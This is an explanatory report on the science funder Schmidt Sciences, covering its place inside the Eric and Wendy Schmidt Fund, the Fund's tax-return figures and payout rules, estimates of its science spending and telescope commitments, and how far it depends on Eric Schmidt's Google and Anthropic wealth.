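# Schmidt Sciences: how much it spends and the Google fortune that pays for it

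## What is Schmidt Sciences, and which legal bodies hold its money?

Schmidt Sciences is an American non-profit that funds scientific research. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded it in 2024 to bring their science programmes together. It has five centres: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and "science systems", a broad category that includes awards to individual researchers.

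According to its *FAQs*, Schmidt Sciences is a limited liability company (LLC) and a subsidiary of The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (the Fund), the couple's private foundation. Schmidt Sciences has no known published budget, so the Fund's tax returns, which go back to 2013, are the closest available substitute for its accounts.

Much of Schmidt Sciences' work is older than the organisation. In 2017 the Schmidts set up Schmidt Futures, which backed talented people in many fields, including science. In a fact sheet, Schmidt Futures (2022) listed the Schmidt Science Fellows and a climate-modelling network, the Virtual Earth System Research Institute, alongside a commission on New York and a fund for Afghanistan. AI2050, which funds research on how AI could benefit society by the middle of the century, also began there and now has pages on the Schmidt Sciences website.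 Wikipedia's *Schmidt Sciences* calls the organisation a spin-off of Schmidt Futures.

The Fund was already paying for a good deal of this science before 2024. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Form 990-PF* (2022) lists 2021 grants of about $7.1 million to the Rhodes Trust in Oxford for the Science Fellows, $2.8 million to France's national research centre for two of the climate-modelling projects, and $500,000 each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Tel Aviv University for researchers in the Polymath programme. The Polymath awards now carry the Schmidt Sciences name, and in September 2026 the organisation's *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* announced up to $20 million for eight more researchers. The Fund probably kept paying for these programmes when Schmidt Sciences took over managing them in 2024.

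### How the money reaches a laboratory

The money comes from Eric Schmidt's personal wealth, which he got largely from the stock Google paid him as chief executive, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Risk Capital in Action*. He and his wife, Wendy, give part of it to the Fund. The Fund's accounts record these gifts as contributions received, which totaled $255.3 million in 2024, according to *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, ProPublica's collection of the foundation's tax returns. As directors, the Schmidts can guide how the Fund uses the gifts, but they cannot take the money back for themselves. The Fund invests whatever it does not spend.

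Schmidt Sciences then decides which research to support. It does not accept unsolicited proposals. Its staff look for candidates themselves or publish open calls. A lead researcher may submit no more than two new proposals to any one call in a calendar year. Schmidt Sciences still reviews thousands of proposals a year.

A successful applicant works under an award agreement. Universities usually want a share of each grant for indirect costs, meaning buildings, administration and other expenses that no single project causes. Schmidt Sciences pays none by default. Where an agreement does allow them, they may not exceed 10% of the total award, a member of staff must approve the rate in advance, and the budget must list the amount on its own line. The host institution has to cover the rest of its indirect costs from other sources.

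The last trace of the money is often an acknowledgement in a paper. *NSF-SciFy* (2025), a study that extracts scientific claims from the US National Science Foundation's database of awards, credits "the AI2050 program at Schmidt Sciences" and gives a grant number. It also credits the foundation itself and two American defence and intelligence research agencies. Because a Schmidt award can be one of several paying for the same work, a list of papers with Schmidt support is a poor guide to how much the organisation spent on them.

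### What a private foundation must pay out and publish

A private foundation is a tax-exempt charity that usually gets its money from one person or family. Because it does not depend on the public for donations, American law imposes two main duties on it. It must distribute a minimum amount each year and publish its tax return, Form 990-PF.

The form is unusually informative for a private fortune. It shows the foundation's assets at market value, the gifts it received, its investment income and its running costs. It also lists the pay of officers and the best-paid staff, the five largest contractors, and the recipient, purpose and amount of every grant. One column shows charitable disbursements, the cash spent on charitable purposes during the year, including programme and administrative costs as well as grants. The Fund's charitable disbursements in 2021 were $60.2 million, of which $35.7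 million was grants.

The minimum is calculated a little differently from the 5% of a foundation's assets that people often cite. The 2021 return shows the calculation line by line.

| Step in the Fund's 2021 calculation | US$ million |
|---|---:|
| Average securities and cash over the year, plus other investments | 1,270.4 |
| Less 1.5%, which the rules treat as working cash | −19.1 |
| Base for the rule | 1,251.3 |
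| 5% of that base | 62.6 |
| Less taxes, plus a small recovery from earlier payments | −1.3 |
| Minimum distribution for the year | 61.2 |
| Distributions that counted towards it | 62.5 |

The Fund distributed $1.3 million more than its required minimum. A foundation can count such an excess toward its minimums for the next five years. With surpluses from 2019 and 2020, the Fund carried $62.1 million of credit into 2022, slightly more than its minimum for 2021. A foundation that falls short has until the end of the following year to make up the difference before a penalty tax applies.

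The 5% rule is based on a foundation's average assets over the year, so a fast-growing foundation can meet it while paying out less than 5% of its year-end assets. The Fund met the rule in full in 2021, but its total assets grew from $1.06 billion to $1.72 billion that year, so its payout ratio (charitable disbursements divided by year-end total assets) was only about 3.5%.

### Why Schmidt Sciences appears only inside the Fund's return

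American tax law has no separate category for an LLC. Unless it chooses otherwise, an LLC with a single owner is a "disregarded entity", which means the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats its income, staff and spending as the owner's. When the owner is a charity, the LLC is treated for tax purposes like a department of that charity and shares its exemption. In other respects it is still a separate company and can sign contracts and employ people.

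Schmidt Sciences seems to fit this pattern. Its FAQ gives the Fund's taxpayer number, and the Fund's 2024 return, as reproduced by ProPublica, lists Stuart Feldman, president of Schmidt Sciences, with pay of $683,667. If the IRS does treat the two as one, a transfer from the Fund to Schmidt Sciences is not a grant and need not be reported anywhere. The return would show the payments they make to others, such as a university or a supplier. No line on the form gives the total spending of Schmidt Sciences alone.

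Convergent Research, which sets up temporary, tightly focused research organisations, is an example of a subsidiary that left the Fund. In 2021 it was one of the Fund's own activities. The Fund reported spending $1.0 million on it that year and named its chief executive among the foundation's managers. The Fund later gave the company away, and it became an ordinary grantee. GrantExec's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* lists $8.2 million in cash and an "LLC interest" worth $964,687, both granted to Convergent Research Inc.

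Schmidt Sciences is an LLC, but it belongs to a foundation, so whatever it spends from the Fund comes under the foundation's disclosure rules. Several other technology donors use LLCs differently. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose one for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015, and critics objected that a donor's LLC does not have to disclose where its money goes, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tracking a Quarter Century of Giving* (2025).

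### The neighbours: other Schmidt bodies

The Fund owns or runs more than Schmidt Sciences. The Special Competitive Studies Project studies how the United States can stay competitive as AI and other technologies reshape its security and economy. The Fund spent $2.0 million on the project in 2021 and paid its chief executive, Yll Bajraktari, a salary until May 2023. The 2024 return still lists him as chief executive, but without pay, which suggests that another body now employs him. However, the Fund paid the project's executive vice president $418,971 that year.

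Agog works with immersive media such as virtual reality. Wendy Schmidt discusses her interest in the field in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropist Wendy Schmidt believes science and immersive media can inspire action* (2025). The 2024 return also lists John Redd, chief executive of "SILC", with pay of $344,442. The initials almost certainly stand for the Schmidt Initiative for Long Covid, a programme on the disease's lasting effects, though the Fund does not explain them in its list of officers. None of these projects is part of Schmidt Sciences, but their costs are included in the same accounts.

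The Schmidt Family Foundation, which the couple created in 2006, is a private foundation separate from the Fund, with its own taxpayer number and Form 990-PF. Wendy Schmidt is its president, and it focuses on energy, farming, human rights and the oceans. It was the larger of the two foundations in 2021, with assets of $2.28 billion according to InfluenceWatch's *Schmidt Family Foundation*. The Schmidt Ocean Institute, which the couple founded in 2009, is separate too.

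The Schmidts have ten grant-making organisations, by the Chronicle's count. *Philanthropy 50* (Di Mento, 2026) put the couple's giving for 2025 at $774.9 million. Such totals cover far more than science and are of little use for understanding any one of the ten organisations.

### Schmidt Futures and the payments of 2021

Schmidt Futures has had the most complicated arrangement. It long ran through Futures Action Network LLC, a for-profit company, and drew on several kinds of money. According to a Schmidt Ocean Institute press release, Schmidt Futures used "gifts, grants, investments and startup activity" to support charitable, educational and commercial efforts, not all of which a private foundation could have funded as charity.

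The 2021 return shows how the company and the foundation worked together. The Fund held the charitable money and told applicants to write to Schmidt Futures. It paid Futures Action Network $11,036,128 as "grant advisor", more than any other contractor. The fee equalled 31% of the grants the Fund paid that year. The return does not separate the cost of choosing grantees from that of other work, such as running the Fund's own programmes, which included Rise, a $10.4 million scheme for talented teenagers.

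Another $2,353,580 went to Hillspire LLC, the Schmidts' family office, which manages the family's investments and affairs. Hillspire provided legal, computing, investment and accounting services. Both companies gave the same Palo Alto address as the Fund.

The law restricts payments of this kind. A private foundation may not do most kinds of business with "disqualified persons", a group that covers its major donors, their close relatives and companies they control, but it may pay them reasonable sums for services it needs. The Fund reported that in 2021 it exchanged services with disqualified persons and paid compensation to some of them, and that every case came within the permitted exceptions. That part of the form does not require names, but a family office is an obvious candidate.

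Schmidt Futures Projects, LLC, another subsidiary of the Fund, now operates the initiative, according to Schmidt Futures' *Frequently asked questions*. The page denies any role for Google or its parent, Alphabet. It attributes the initiative's earlier activities to "charitable and non-charitable capital," so tax returns from those years covered only the charitable part of its work.

### Who controls the Fund

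The Fund's 2024 return lists Eric Schmidt as president and director and Wendy Schmidt as a director. Neither takes a salary. The return lists no other directors. A third director, Eric Braverman, left in August 2023. He had earned $580,800 in 2021 for what the Fund reported as a full-time post. The Schmidts thus supply the gifts to the foundation and also decide how it uses them. Federal tax law does not require a private foundation to appoint outside directors.

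According to a 2025 share-ownership filing on CapEdge, Eric Schmidt is a director and vice president of both the Schmidt Family Foundation and the Schmidt Ocean Institute. These two bodies and the Fund each hold shares in their own names, so they are separate owners, though their boards overlap.

### Does money also flow outside the Fund?

According to its FAQ, Schmidt Sciences applies its policy on indirect costs to any funding it "recommends from any source". This wording suggests that not all of the funding comes from its parent.

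"Recommends" is also the usual term for what donors do with a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. The donor makes an irrevocable gift, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends grants, which the charity makes in its own name. The charity publishes its grants but does not have to reveal whose account paid for each one. If the Schmidts had such an account and Schmidt Sciences advised on it, the awards would not appear on the Fund's return.

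There is no direct evidence that they do. On its form for 2021, the Fund answered "No" to whether it had given money to a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advised. That answer covers only the foundation's own gifts in that year, three years before Schmidt Sciences existed, and not gifts the couple might make personally. The phrase could also have a more ordinary meaning, such as that staff recommend grants to the Fund's board or to another Schmidt charity. According to Wikipedia, Schmidt Sciences already supports an ocean-chemistry research network together with the Schmidt Ocean Institute, although the institute's share may not be cash.

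Some announcements also don't make clear who is paying. In January 2026, Schmidt Sciences posted coverage under its astrophysics centre of a planned private space telescope. The Astronomy.com headline named Eric and Wendy Schmidt as the funders and didn't mention the foundation or the LLC. The Fund's return can therefore overstate or understate Schmidt Sciences' giving, because it includes projects that have nothing to do with Schmidt Sciences and would leave out any award that Schmidt Sciences arranged but someone else paid for.

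## How much does Schmidt Sciences spend, and how much has it promised?

The Fund that owns Schmidt Sciences spent $315.9 million on charitable purposes in 2024, the latest year with a published tax return. Judging by its list of grants, very roughly $200 million to $250 million of this went to science. The main commitments Schmidt Sciences has announced outside AI since mid-2024 total about $186 million over several years. A set of four telescopes, announced in January 2026, could cost more than twice that total.

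### What the Fund paid out from 2019 to 2024

The tax returns collected by ProPublica give two yearly totals. Charitable disbursements count the cash paid out. Total expenses come from the Fund's accounts, which count a grant when the Fund promises it. This total also includes taxes and the cost of managing investments.

| Year | Charitable disbursements (US$ million) | Total expenses (US$ million) |
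|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| 2020 | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| 2021 | 60.2 | 78.3 |
| 2022 | 160.4 | 186.1 |
| 2023 | 254.7 | 374.7 |
| 2024 | 315.9 | 313.0 |

Disbursements grew fivefold between 2021 and 2024. About three-quarters of that increase came before Schmidt Sciences was created and took over the spending.

In 2023 the Fund's expenses exceeded its disbursements by $120 million. Much of the gap was probably grants promised but not yet paid, since the Fund's liabilities doubled that year, from $73.4 million to $148.8 million. The Fund paid out more cash in 2024 than in 2023, but Granted AI, a website for grant seekers, concludes that giving peaked in 2023 because it treats the $374.7 million as money given away.

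The series stops at 2024. The Fund filed its 2021 return in mid-November 2022, and on the same timetable it would not file its 2025 return until November 2026. Kindora's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, a profile on another site for grant seekers, labels its figures 2025, but the assets, revenue and expenses are those in the 2024 return.

### Was it $228.7 million or $244.1 million in grants?

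Websites differ on how much of the 2024 money went to grants. Kindora lists $228.7 million, while Grantable's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for* lists $244.1 million across 379 grants. Granted AI lists both figures, one as "total giving" and the other as "grants paid".

Both numbers are probably right. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* tell foundations to report grants as recorded in their accounts in column (a) and as paid in cash in column (d). In its *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), which covers 2021, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation entered $36,335,916 in column (a) and $35,697,623 in column (d). The difference of $638,293 is exactly the amount by which its unpaid grants grew during the year.

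For 2024, the $244.1 million is almost certainly the cash figure. Subtracting it from the year's disbursements leaves $71.8 million for salaries, programmes and other charitable costs. Subtracting $228.7 million from total expenses leaves $84.3 million, which should be the larger remainder because it also includes taxes and investment costs. Swapping the grant figures would leave $87.2 million of disbursements but only $69.0 million of expenses, which makes little sense. The Fund therefore seems to have paid out about $15 million more in grants than it newly promised that year.

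Granted AI gives a much larger number, $918.2 million, as the Fund's "annual income". This looks like gross receipts, which include the full price of every investment the Fund sold. Revenue includes only the gain. In 2021, for example, the Fund sold investments for $169.0 million but counted only the $47.9 million gain as revenue. The IRS (2000) added a line for gross sale prices to the form to help calculate gross receipts. The Fund's revenue in 2024 was $406.8 million. If its gross receipts that year were $918.2 million, it sold about $648 million of investments and may have reinvested much of the money.

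### How much of the money went to science?

The disbursements also paid for the Fund's projects outside Schmidt Sciences. Granted AI reproduces what appears to be the 2022 return, in which the Rise scheme for teenagers cost $22.8 million and the Special Competitive Studies Project cost $13.4 million. Together they equalled more than a fifth of that year's disbursements.

Grants are easier to sort by their stated purposes. Kindora lists the fifty largest from 2024, which total $172.8 million, or 71% of the cash the Fund paid in grants that year.

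| Purpose of the fifty largest grants in 2024 | Grants | US$ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research, research tools and science fellowships | 40 | 126.5 |
| Partly scientific, or unclear | 6 | 25.9 |
| Not science | 4 | 20.4 |

The four grants outside science were $10 million for the Obama Presidential Center, $5.9 million in Rise awards, $3 million for an employee assistance fund at Lotusland in Santa Barbara, and $1.5 million for a crisis response programme. Nearly half of the unclear money was one $12.5 million grant towards the general running costs of the Rhodes Trust, which administers both Rise and the Schmidt Science Fellows. The rest went to education technology, the Quad Fellowship for science and technology students from four countries, computer science in Italy, and two practical climate projects.

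Science received between 73% and 88% of the money in the fifty largest grants, depending on how one classifies the unclear ones. If the other 329 grants had the same mix, the Fund paid about $179 million to $215 million in science grants. The mix may have been different, since many of the smaller grants, which averaged about $216,000, could have gone to things like leadership programmes.

The $71.8 million that was not grants is harder to divide. It covers the staff of Schmidt Sciences, but also the costs of running Rise, the competitiveness project and the other Schmidt initiatives. If between a third and a half of it supported science, which is a guess, the total for 2024 comes to between $203 million and $251 million.

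Even an exact figure for science would not be the budget of Schmidt Sciences. Convergent Research, the Fund's former subsidiary, received six of the fifty largest grants, worth $26.0 million, and Kyutai, an AI laboratory in Paris, received $10.4 million. The list does not show who inside the Schmidt organisations chose these grants. If Schmidt Sciences did not, its own spending was up to $36 million lower.

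The method works less well for earlier years, when the Fund was a more general charity. In 2021 two of its larger grants, $5 million for an emergency fund for schools and $3 million for America's Frontier Fund, made up 22% of the grant money it paid.

### What the announced commitments cost in a year

Schmidt Sciences does not publish a running total of what it has promised. Its president, Stuart Feldman, describes its first impact report, the *2025 Impact Report*, as "not a comprehensive accounting of everything we support", and the report's introduction gives no spending total. The alternative is to collect individual announcements, mostly from Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates*.

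The table below spreads each commitment evenly over five years. The carbon cycle programme and the 2024 Polymath awards, which fund established professors to move into a new field, run for five years. For the other programmes, five years is an assumption.

| Announced | Commitment | Total (US$ million) | Per year over five years (US$ million) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| July 2024 | Using farm and industrial waste as raw materials | 47.3 | 9.5 |
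| September 2024 | Six Polymaths | up to 15.0 | 3.0 |
| October 2025 | Carbon cycle | 45.0 | 9.0 |
| March 2026 | Global freshwater | 33.0 | 6.6 |
| August 2026 | Applying climate models | 26.0 | 5.2 |
| September 2026 | Eight Polymaths | up to 20.0 | 4.0 |
| | **Total** | **186.3** | **37.3** |

The Polymath awards show how yearly spending can be much smaller than the amount promised. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Six Professors Named Schmidt Science Polymaths* (2024), each of the six can receive up to $2.5 million over five years, or $500,000 a year. The Fund paid the same yearly amount for each of two earlier Polymaths in 2021. The 2026 awards are also worth $2.5 million each, so on the same terms the eight new researchers will cost up to $4 million a year, for a total of up to $20 million over five years.

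The yearly cost grows, though, when a programme takes in new people every year. If Schmidt Sciences kept naming eight Polymaths a year on these terms, after five years it would be paying forty at once. That would cost $20 million a year, the same as the headline figure for one group.

Several of the larger climate and bioscience commitments are "virtual institutes", networks of research teams at different universities that work on related problems, each with its own grant. The waste programme in the first row, the Virtual Institute on Feedstocks of the Future, is one of them. Schmidt Sciences set it up jointly with the Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Schmidt Sciences Awards $47.3 Million for Feedstock Research*, so some of the money may not be Schmidt's.

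The institute's funding went to five projects, and the 2024 grant list has five large grants that fit its purpose: seaweed at Princeton, mixed plant and municipal waste at Wisconsin, separation methods at Battelle, industrial by-products at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and farm waste in California through Berkeley. They total $8.7 million, a little under a fifth of the commitment. At that rate the money would last about five and a half years, so the five-year assumption looks reasonable here.

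Such commitments can run for years without a new announcement, as an older virtual institute for climate modelling shows. The Fund paid France's national research centre $2.7 million for its sea-ice project in 2021 and was still paying $2.3 million for it in 2024. Three other climate-modelling projects, led by the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), New York University and the University of Reading, received a total of $8.6 million in 2024.

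Old commitments like these are one reason the announced total is so much smaller than the spending on the tax return. The six announcements in the table come to $37.3 million a year, or 12% of the Fund's disbursements in 2024. The table also leaves out AI, the Schmidt Science Fellows, general support for institutions and an ocean research institute that Schmidt Sciences launched in June 2024. An estimate of the organisation's size based on its press releases would probably be far too low.

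### What became of the $1 billion talent pledge?

In 2019, before Schmidt Sciences existed, Eric and Wendy Schmidt promised $1 billion to find and support talented people around the world. Its best-known programme was Rise, and the Schmidts also supported science fellowships and other awards for individuals. Granted AI still lists the $1 billion as a public commitment, but it belongs to the Schmidt Futures period and is separate from the commitments above.

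There seems to be no public account of how much of the $1 billion pledged to support talent they have paid. According to its tax returns, the Fund disbursed $841 million from 2020 to 2024 for all purposes, including telescopes, climate models and staff. Even if all of that had counted as support for talent, the Fund alone could not have completed the pledge by the end of 2024.

The real share must be much smaller. Granted AI roughly estimates that talent programmes, including AI2050 and the Science Fellows, take 35% to 40% of the Fund's money, which would be about $295 million to $335 million over those five years. That estimate may be wrong, since the site has made mistakes over income and giving. Other Schmidt organisations could also have paid part of the pledge. Still, at least one programme from the pledge continues. In 2024 the Fund paid for awards to 305 people in Rise and spent $15.1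 million on the Schmidt Science Fellows.

### The cost of the Schmidt Observatory System

Schmidt Sciences has given no official price for its largest promise, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Observatory System, which it announced in January 2026. The system consists of a space telescope, Lazuli, and three observatories on the ground. Lazuli's mirror will be about three metres across, wider than the Hubble Space Telescope's. The ground observatories will take images of the sky, split starlight into its colours and detect radio waves. All four are due to be working by 2029.

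Schmidt Sciences declined to say what the system would cost. Press reports put Lazuli alone at hundreds of millions of dollars, and one estimated at least half a billion for all four telescopes. Space telescopes have often run over budget, so half a billion dollars may be too low.

Half a billion dollars spread evenly over the four years from 2026 to 2029 is $125 million a year. That is more than three times the yearly cost of the six commitments in the table above and about 40% of what the Fund disbursed in 2024. Actual payments would be uneven, and probably largest while contractors build and launch Lazuli.

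Some of this work began earlier. The 2024 grant list includes $7.2 million to Caltech for a radio array, $2.0 million to the University of North Carolina for the Argus optical observatory and $1.4 million to the University of Arizona for a telescope that studies spectra. These grants match the three ground observatories and total $10.7 million. $125 million would be nearly twelve times as much. If the Fund paid the full $125 million and kept its other spending at the 2024 level, its yearly total would rise to about $430 million.

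But the increase might not show up in the disbursement series. Form 990-PF has a separate line for money a foundation spends on buying assets for its own charitable use, and in 2021 the Fund reported $2.2 million there, on top of its disbursements. Grants to universities for the ground observatories would count as disbursements. If the Fund or Schmidt Sciences buys Lazuli and keeps it, much of the cost could go on the separate line. If Eric Schmidt pays for the telescope himself, the Fund's return would not include that money.

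## How far does the money depend on Eric Schmidt's Google fortune?

The money depends almost entirely on Schmidt's Google fortune, at least for now. Eric and Wendy Schmidt supply nearly all of the Fund's new gifts, and in 2024 those gifts equalled 81% of what it disbursed. If the gifts stopped and spending stayed the same, the Fund would run out of money in about five years. The fortune began with Google stock, but a growing part of it is now in other companies, including the AI developer Anthropic.

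### How Google made Eric Schmidt rich

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, according to the Computer History Museum's *Eric E. Schmidt*. When he joined, Google was a private start-up, and it sold him about 14.3 million shares at $0.30 each, or $4.3 million. Google went public in August 2004 at $85 a share, which made those shares worth about $1.2 billion.

His salary added little to his fortune after that. His base pay was $1 a year from 2004 to 2010. Google gave him another $100 million in stock when he stepped down as chief executive in 2011. He stayed on as executive chairman until the start of 2018 and left the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019.

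Schmidt has sold part of his Google stock. In February 2013 he announced a plan to sell up to 3.2 million shares, then worth about $2.5 billion. By March 2022 his sales had raised about $4 billion, according to *Risk Capital in Action*.

The same article cites a 2019 filing in which he held roughly 4 million Class C shares, which carry no votes, and options on about 360,000 more. Alphabet split each share into twenty in 2022, so 4 million shares would now be 80 million. On 30 November 2026 Alphabet's shares rose more than 5% to $290.99, according to Kommersant's *Forbes* (2026), a Russian news item about the magazine's billionaire ranking. At that price 80 million shares would be worth about $23 billion. That day's rise would have added about $1.1 billion, more than three times what the Fund disbursed in 2024.

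This is only a rough guide to what he owns today. He may have sold Class C shares since 2019, and the sum leaves out any Class A and Class B shares, which do carry votes. Schmidt (2024) still reported on those two classes as of the end of 2023 in *Schedule 13G*, a form investors file when they own more than 5% of a class of a company's shares.

### What he owns now, and what it is worth

Bloomberg's wealth index put Schmidt's fortune at $57.5 billion in October 2026, excluding his stake in Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's 1% Anthropic stake* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said he owns about 1% of Anthropic, but they did not know whether he had sold any of his original stake.

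Schmidt invested tens of millions of dollars in Anthropic in 2021, when the company was worth $461 million. His money was part of a $124 million funding round, according to *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). A full 1% stake would have been worth about $17.5 billion, or nearly a quarter of his fortune if the rest of it had not changed since October.

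Other estimates of the fortune are much lower. *Risk Capital in Action* gave just over $27 billion in March 2022, and the Associated Press gave more than $25 billion in mid-2025 without saying whose estimate it was. Alphabet's shares have risen from about $175 since then, but that cannot explain the whole difference. Even if all $25 billion had been in Alphabet stock, it would have grown to only about $42 billion.

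The rest probably comes from differences in method. Forbes and Bloomberg can look up the price of a listed share, but they have to estimate what a private company is worth and what a billionaire did with the cash from old share sales. They can also miss a holding, as Bloomberg's index did with Anthropic.

Schmidt has many assets that are hard to value. In 2022 he owned 20% of D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm. He has also backed the AI companies Mistral AI, Reflection AI and World Labs. PitchBook, a data company, links his investment firms and family office to hundreds of venture deals. In March 2025 he took a controlling stake in Relativity Space, a private rocket maker, and became its chief executive.

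His fortune therefore depends less on Google than it once did, but still heavily on technology. Alphabet is a major backer of Anthropic, so bad news for AI could reduce the value of both holdings at once.

### How much the Fund relies on new gifts

The Fund received $1.31 billion in new gifts from 2019 to 2024 and disbursed $0.91 billion, according to the returns collected by ProPublica. The gifts were very uneven.

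| Year | Contributions received (US$ million) | As a share of disbursements | Total assets at year end (US$ million) | Payout ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 106.9 | 156% | 585.8 | 11.7% |
| 2020 | 335.3 | 669% | 1,055.7 | 4.7% |
| 2021 | 359.5 | 597% | 1,715.6 | 3.5% |
| 2022 | 23.3 | 15% | 1,117.7 | 14.3% |
| 2023 | 233.7 | 92% | 1,403.0 | 18.2% |
| 2024 | 255.3 | 81% | 1,589.5 | 19.9% |

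In 2020 and 2021 the Schmidts gave the Fund far more than it spent, which built up a reserve. Every year since then, the Fund has spent more than they gave and covered the difference from its investments. Their giving has also paused before. They gave $279.1 million in 2013, the first year on record, and nothing in 2014 or 2015.

Almost all contributions to the Fund come from the Schmidts. *Risk Capital in Action* reports that the Chronicle of Philanthropy counted $358.5 million from them in 2021. The Fund received $359.5 million in total that year, so other donors gave at most about $1 million, or 0.3%.

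By contrast, the Schmidt Family Foundation, the couple's older foundation, paid for nearly all its spending from 2021 to 2023 with investment returns. It disbursed $372 million in those years and received only $10 million in gifts, yet its net assets rose from $1.73 billion to $1.78 billion. In 2023 alone, it received $1.3 million in gifts and disbursed $152.3 million, according to ProPublica's *The Schmidt Family Foundation*.

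The Family Foundation also received large gifts in earlier years, including $180.9 million in 2019 and $84.3 million in 2020. It now spends a much smaller share of its assets than the Fund does, with a payout ratio of about 8% in 2023, compared with 18% for the Fund.

### How much of the Fund is Alphabet stock?

At the end of 2021, corporate stock made up $1.29 billion of the Fund's $1.72 billion in assets. The balance sheet does not name the companies, but at least some of the stock was in Alphabet. In a 2022 filing on Alphabet shares, Schmidt listed the Fund and the Schmidt Family Foundation among the filers.

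At least some of the gifts came as shares too. In 2019 the couple gave the Fund $107 million in "marketable securities", nearly all of that year's contributions. The 2021 return from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation shows that it sold one batch of publicly traded securities for $37.7 million that had originally cost only $4.9 million. For tax purposes, a foundation that receives shares as a gift takes over the donor's purchase price. A cost this low suggests that someone had bought the securities cheaply long before, as Schmidt did with his Google stock.

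Giving shares instead of cash also saves tax. The Schmidts would owe capital gains tax if they sold the shares themselves, while the Fund paid only 1.39% on its net investment income in 2021.

The Fund probably owned a good deal of stock besides Alphabet's in 2021. It began the year with $760.5 million of stock. Alphabet's share price rose about 65% that year, so this stock would have gained nearly $500 million if it had all been Alphabet and the Fund had kept it. The Fund's actual gains across all its investments, including gains on shares it sold, were about $360 million.

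But the portfolio was not a typical mix of American companies either. In 2021 the Fund received dividends worth about 0.5% of the average value of its securities, well below the market average at the time. Alphabet paid no dividend until 2024.

### The fall of 2022

In the bad market of 2022, the Fund's total assets fell by more than a third, from $1.72 billion to $1.12 billion. Net assets, which are total assets minus debts and unpaid grants, fell by $645 million.

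Spending caused little of this, since the Fund's expenses exceeded its revenue by only $60 million. The other $585 million, equal to 35% of the Fund's net assets at the start of the year, was almost certainly a drop in the market value of its investments. Alphabet's shares fell about 39% in 2022, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 19%.

The Fund's stock must have done much worse than the index. A 19% fall in its stock would have cost the Fund about $245 million, leaving another $340 million of losses, which is more than its other investments were worth in total. Heavy holdings in Alphabet or similar technology companies would explain the difference. The Schmidt Family Foundation seems to have had the same problem, with market losses of about 30%.

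New gifts fell to $23.3 million that year, the lowest figure in the table, just as the investments lost value. The Schmidts may have decided that the Fund had enough after two generous years. They also had a reason to wait, since the tax deduction for donated shares depends on their market price. Disbursements still more than doubled, because the Fund could draw on what it had received in 2020 and 2021.

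### How long could the Fund last without new gifts?

The Fund had net assets of $1.44 billion at the end of 2024 and disbursed $315.9 million that year. At that rate, the assets would last about 4.6 years without new gifts or investment returns.

Investment returns would help, but not very much. If the Fund earns a yearly return r on assets A and spends S at the end of each year, the money lasts for n years:

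n = −ln(1 − rA/S) / ln(1 + r)

With a return of 7%, the Fund's assets would last about 5.7 years. The Fund would earn about $101 million in the first year and spend three times as much, so its assets would shrink and earn less each year. On the same assumptions, the Schmidt Family Foundation could keep spending at its 2023 rate for about 25 years.

Net assets are what the Fund has left after subtracting $149 million of liabilities, which probably include unpaid grants. If the yearly $315.9 million includes paying those liabilities, total assets are the better starting point, and the money would last five years without returns. A market loss like that of 2022 would cut the 4.6-year estimate based on net assets to about three years. The new telescopes would have the same effect if the Fund paid for them and they raised yearly spending to $430 million.

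The Fund would need about $4.5 billion to spend $315.9 million a year indefinitely at a 7% return, even ignoring inflation. That is roughly $3.1 billion more than it has. The shortfall is about 5% of the fortune, which Bloomberg estimates at $57.5 billion, and the Fund's 2024 disbursements were about 0.5% of it. The Schmidts could afford to make up the shortfall, so if the Fund runs short, it will probably be because they chose to stop giving.

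The Schmidts do not seem to have committed themselves to keep giving. On its 2021 balance sheet, the Fund left blank the line for pledges receivable (gifts that donors have promised but not yet paid). As of March 2022, the couple had also not signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth.

The Fund has no real endowment in the legal sense. A permanent endowment is money that a donor forbids the recipient to spend, and it would appear in the accounts as net assets with donor restrictions. In 2021 the Fund reported $1 million in that category and $1.69 billion without restrictions. Its directors could keep the money invested for decades or spend it all within a few years.

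### Does the source of the money create a conflict of interest?

Eric Schmidt got rich from a company that develops AI, and he now owns part of another. He also funds AI research and AI policy work. Critics worry that this funding could serve his financial interests in AI, even if nobody intends it to.

The best-known dispute concerned Schmidt Futures, the initiative from which Schmidt Sciences grew. *Risk Capital in Action* recounts a Politico report of 28 March 2022 that Schmidt and his organisation had an "extraordinary, albeit private, role" in shaping the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Politico also reported that White House ethics officials had repeatedly raised concerns. Schmidt Futures had covered the pay of two people who worked at the office.

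The White House replied that officials had dealt properly with any ethical issues. Schmidt Futures published an account of its relationship with the office and denied any undue influence.

The overlap goes back to at least 2019, when Schmidt held more than $5.3 billion in Alphabet stock while chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He chaired the commission, which advised the government on AI, from 2018 to 2021. He now chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, the Fund-backed group that works on AI and American competitiveness.

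If Schmidt still has 1% of Anthropic, a policy that raised the company's value by 2% from its first-day level would make him about $350 million richer, which is more than he and his wife gave the Fund in 2024. He could influence research without giving any instructions, because researchers who hope for another grant may avoid questions that could annoy him, and a foundation can shape a field by choosing which problems to fund.

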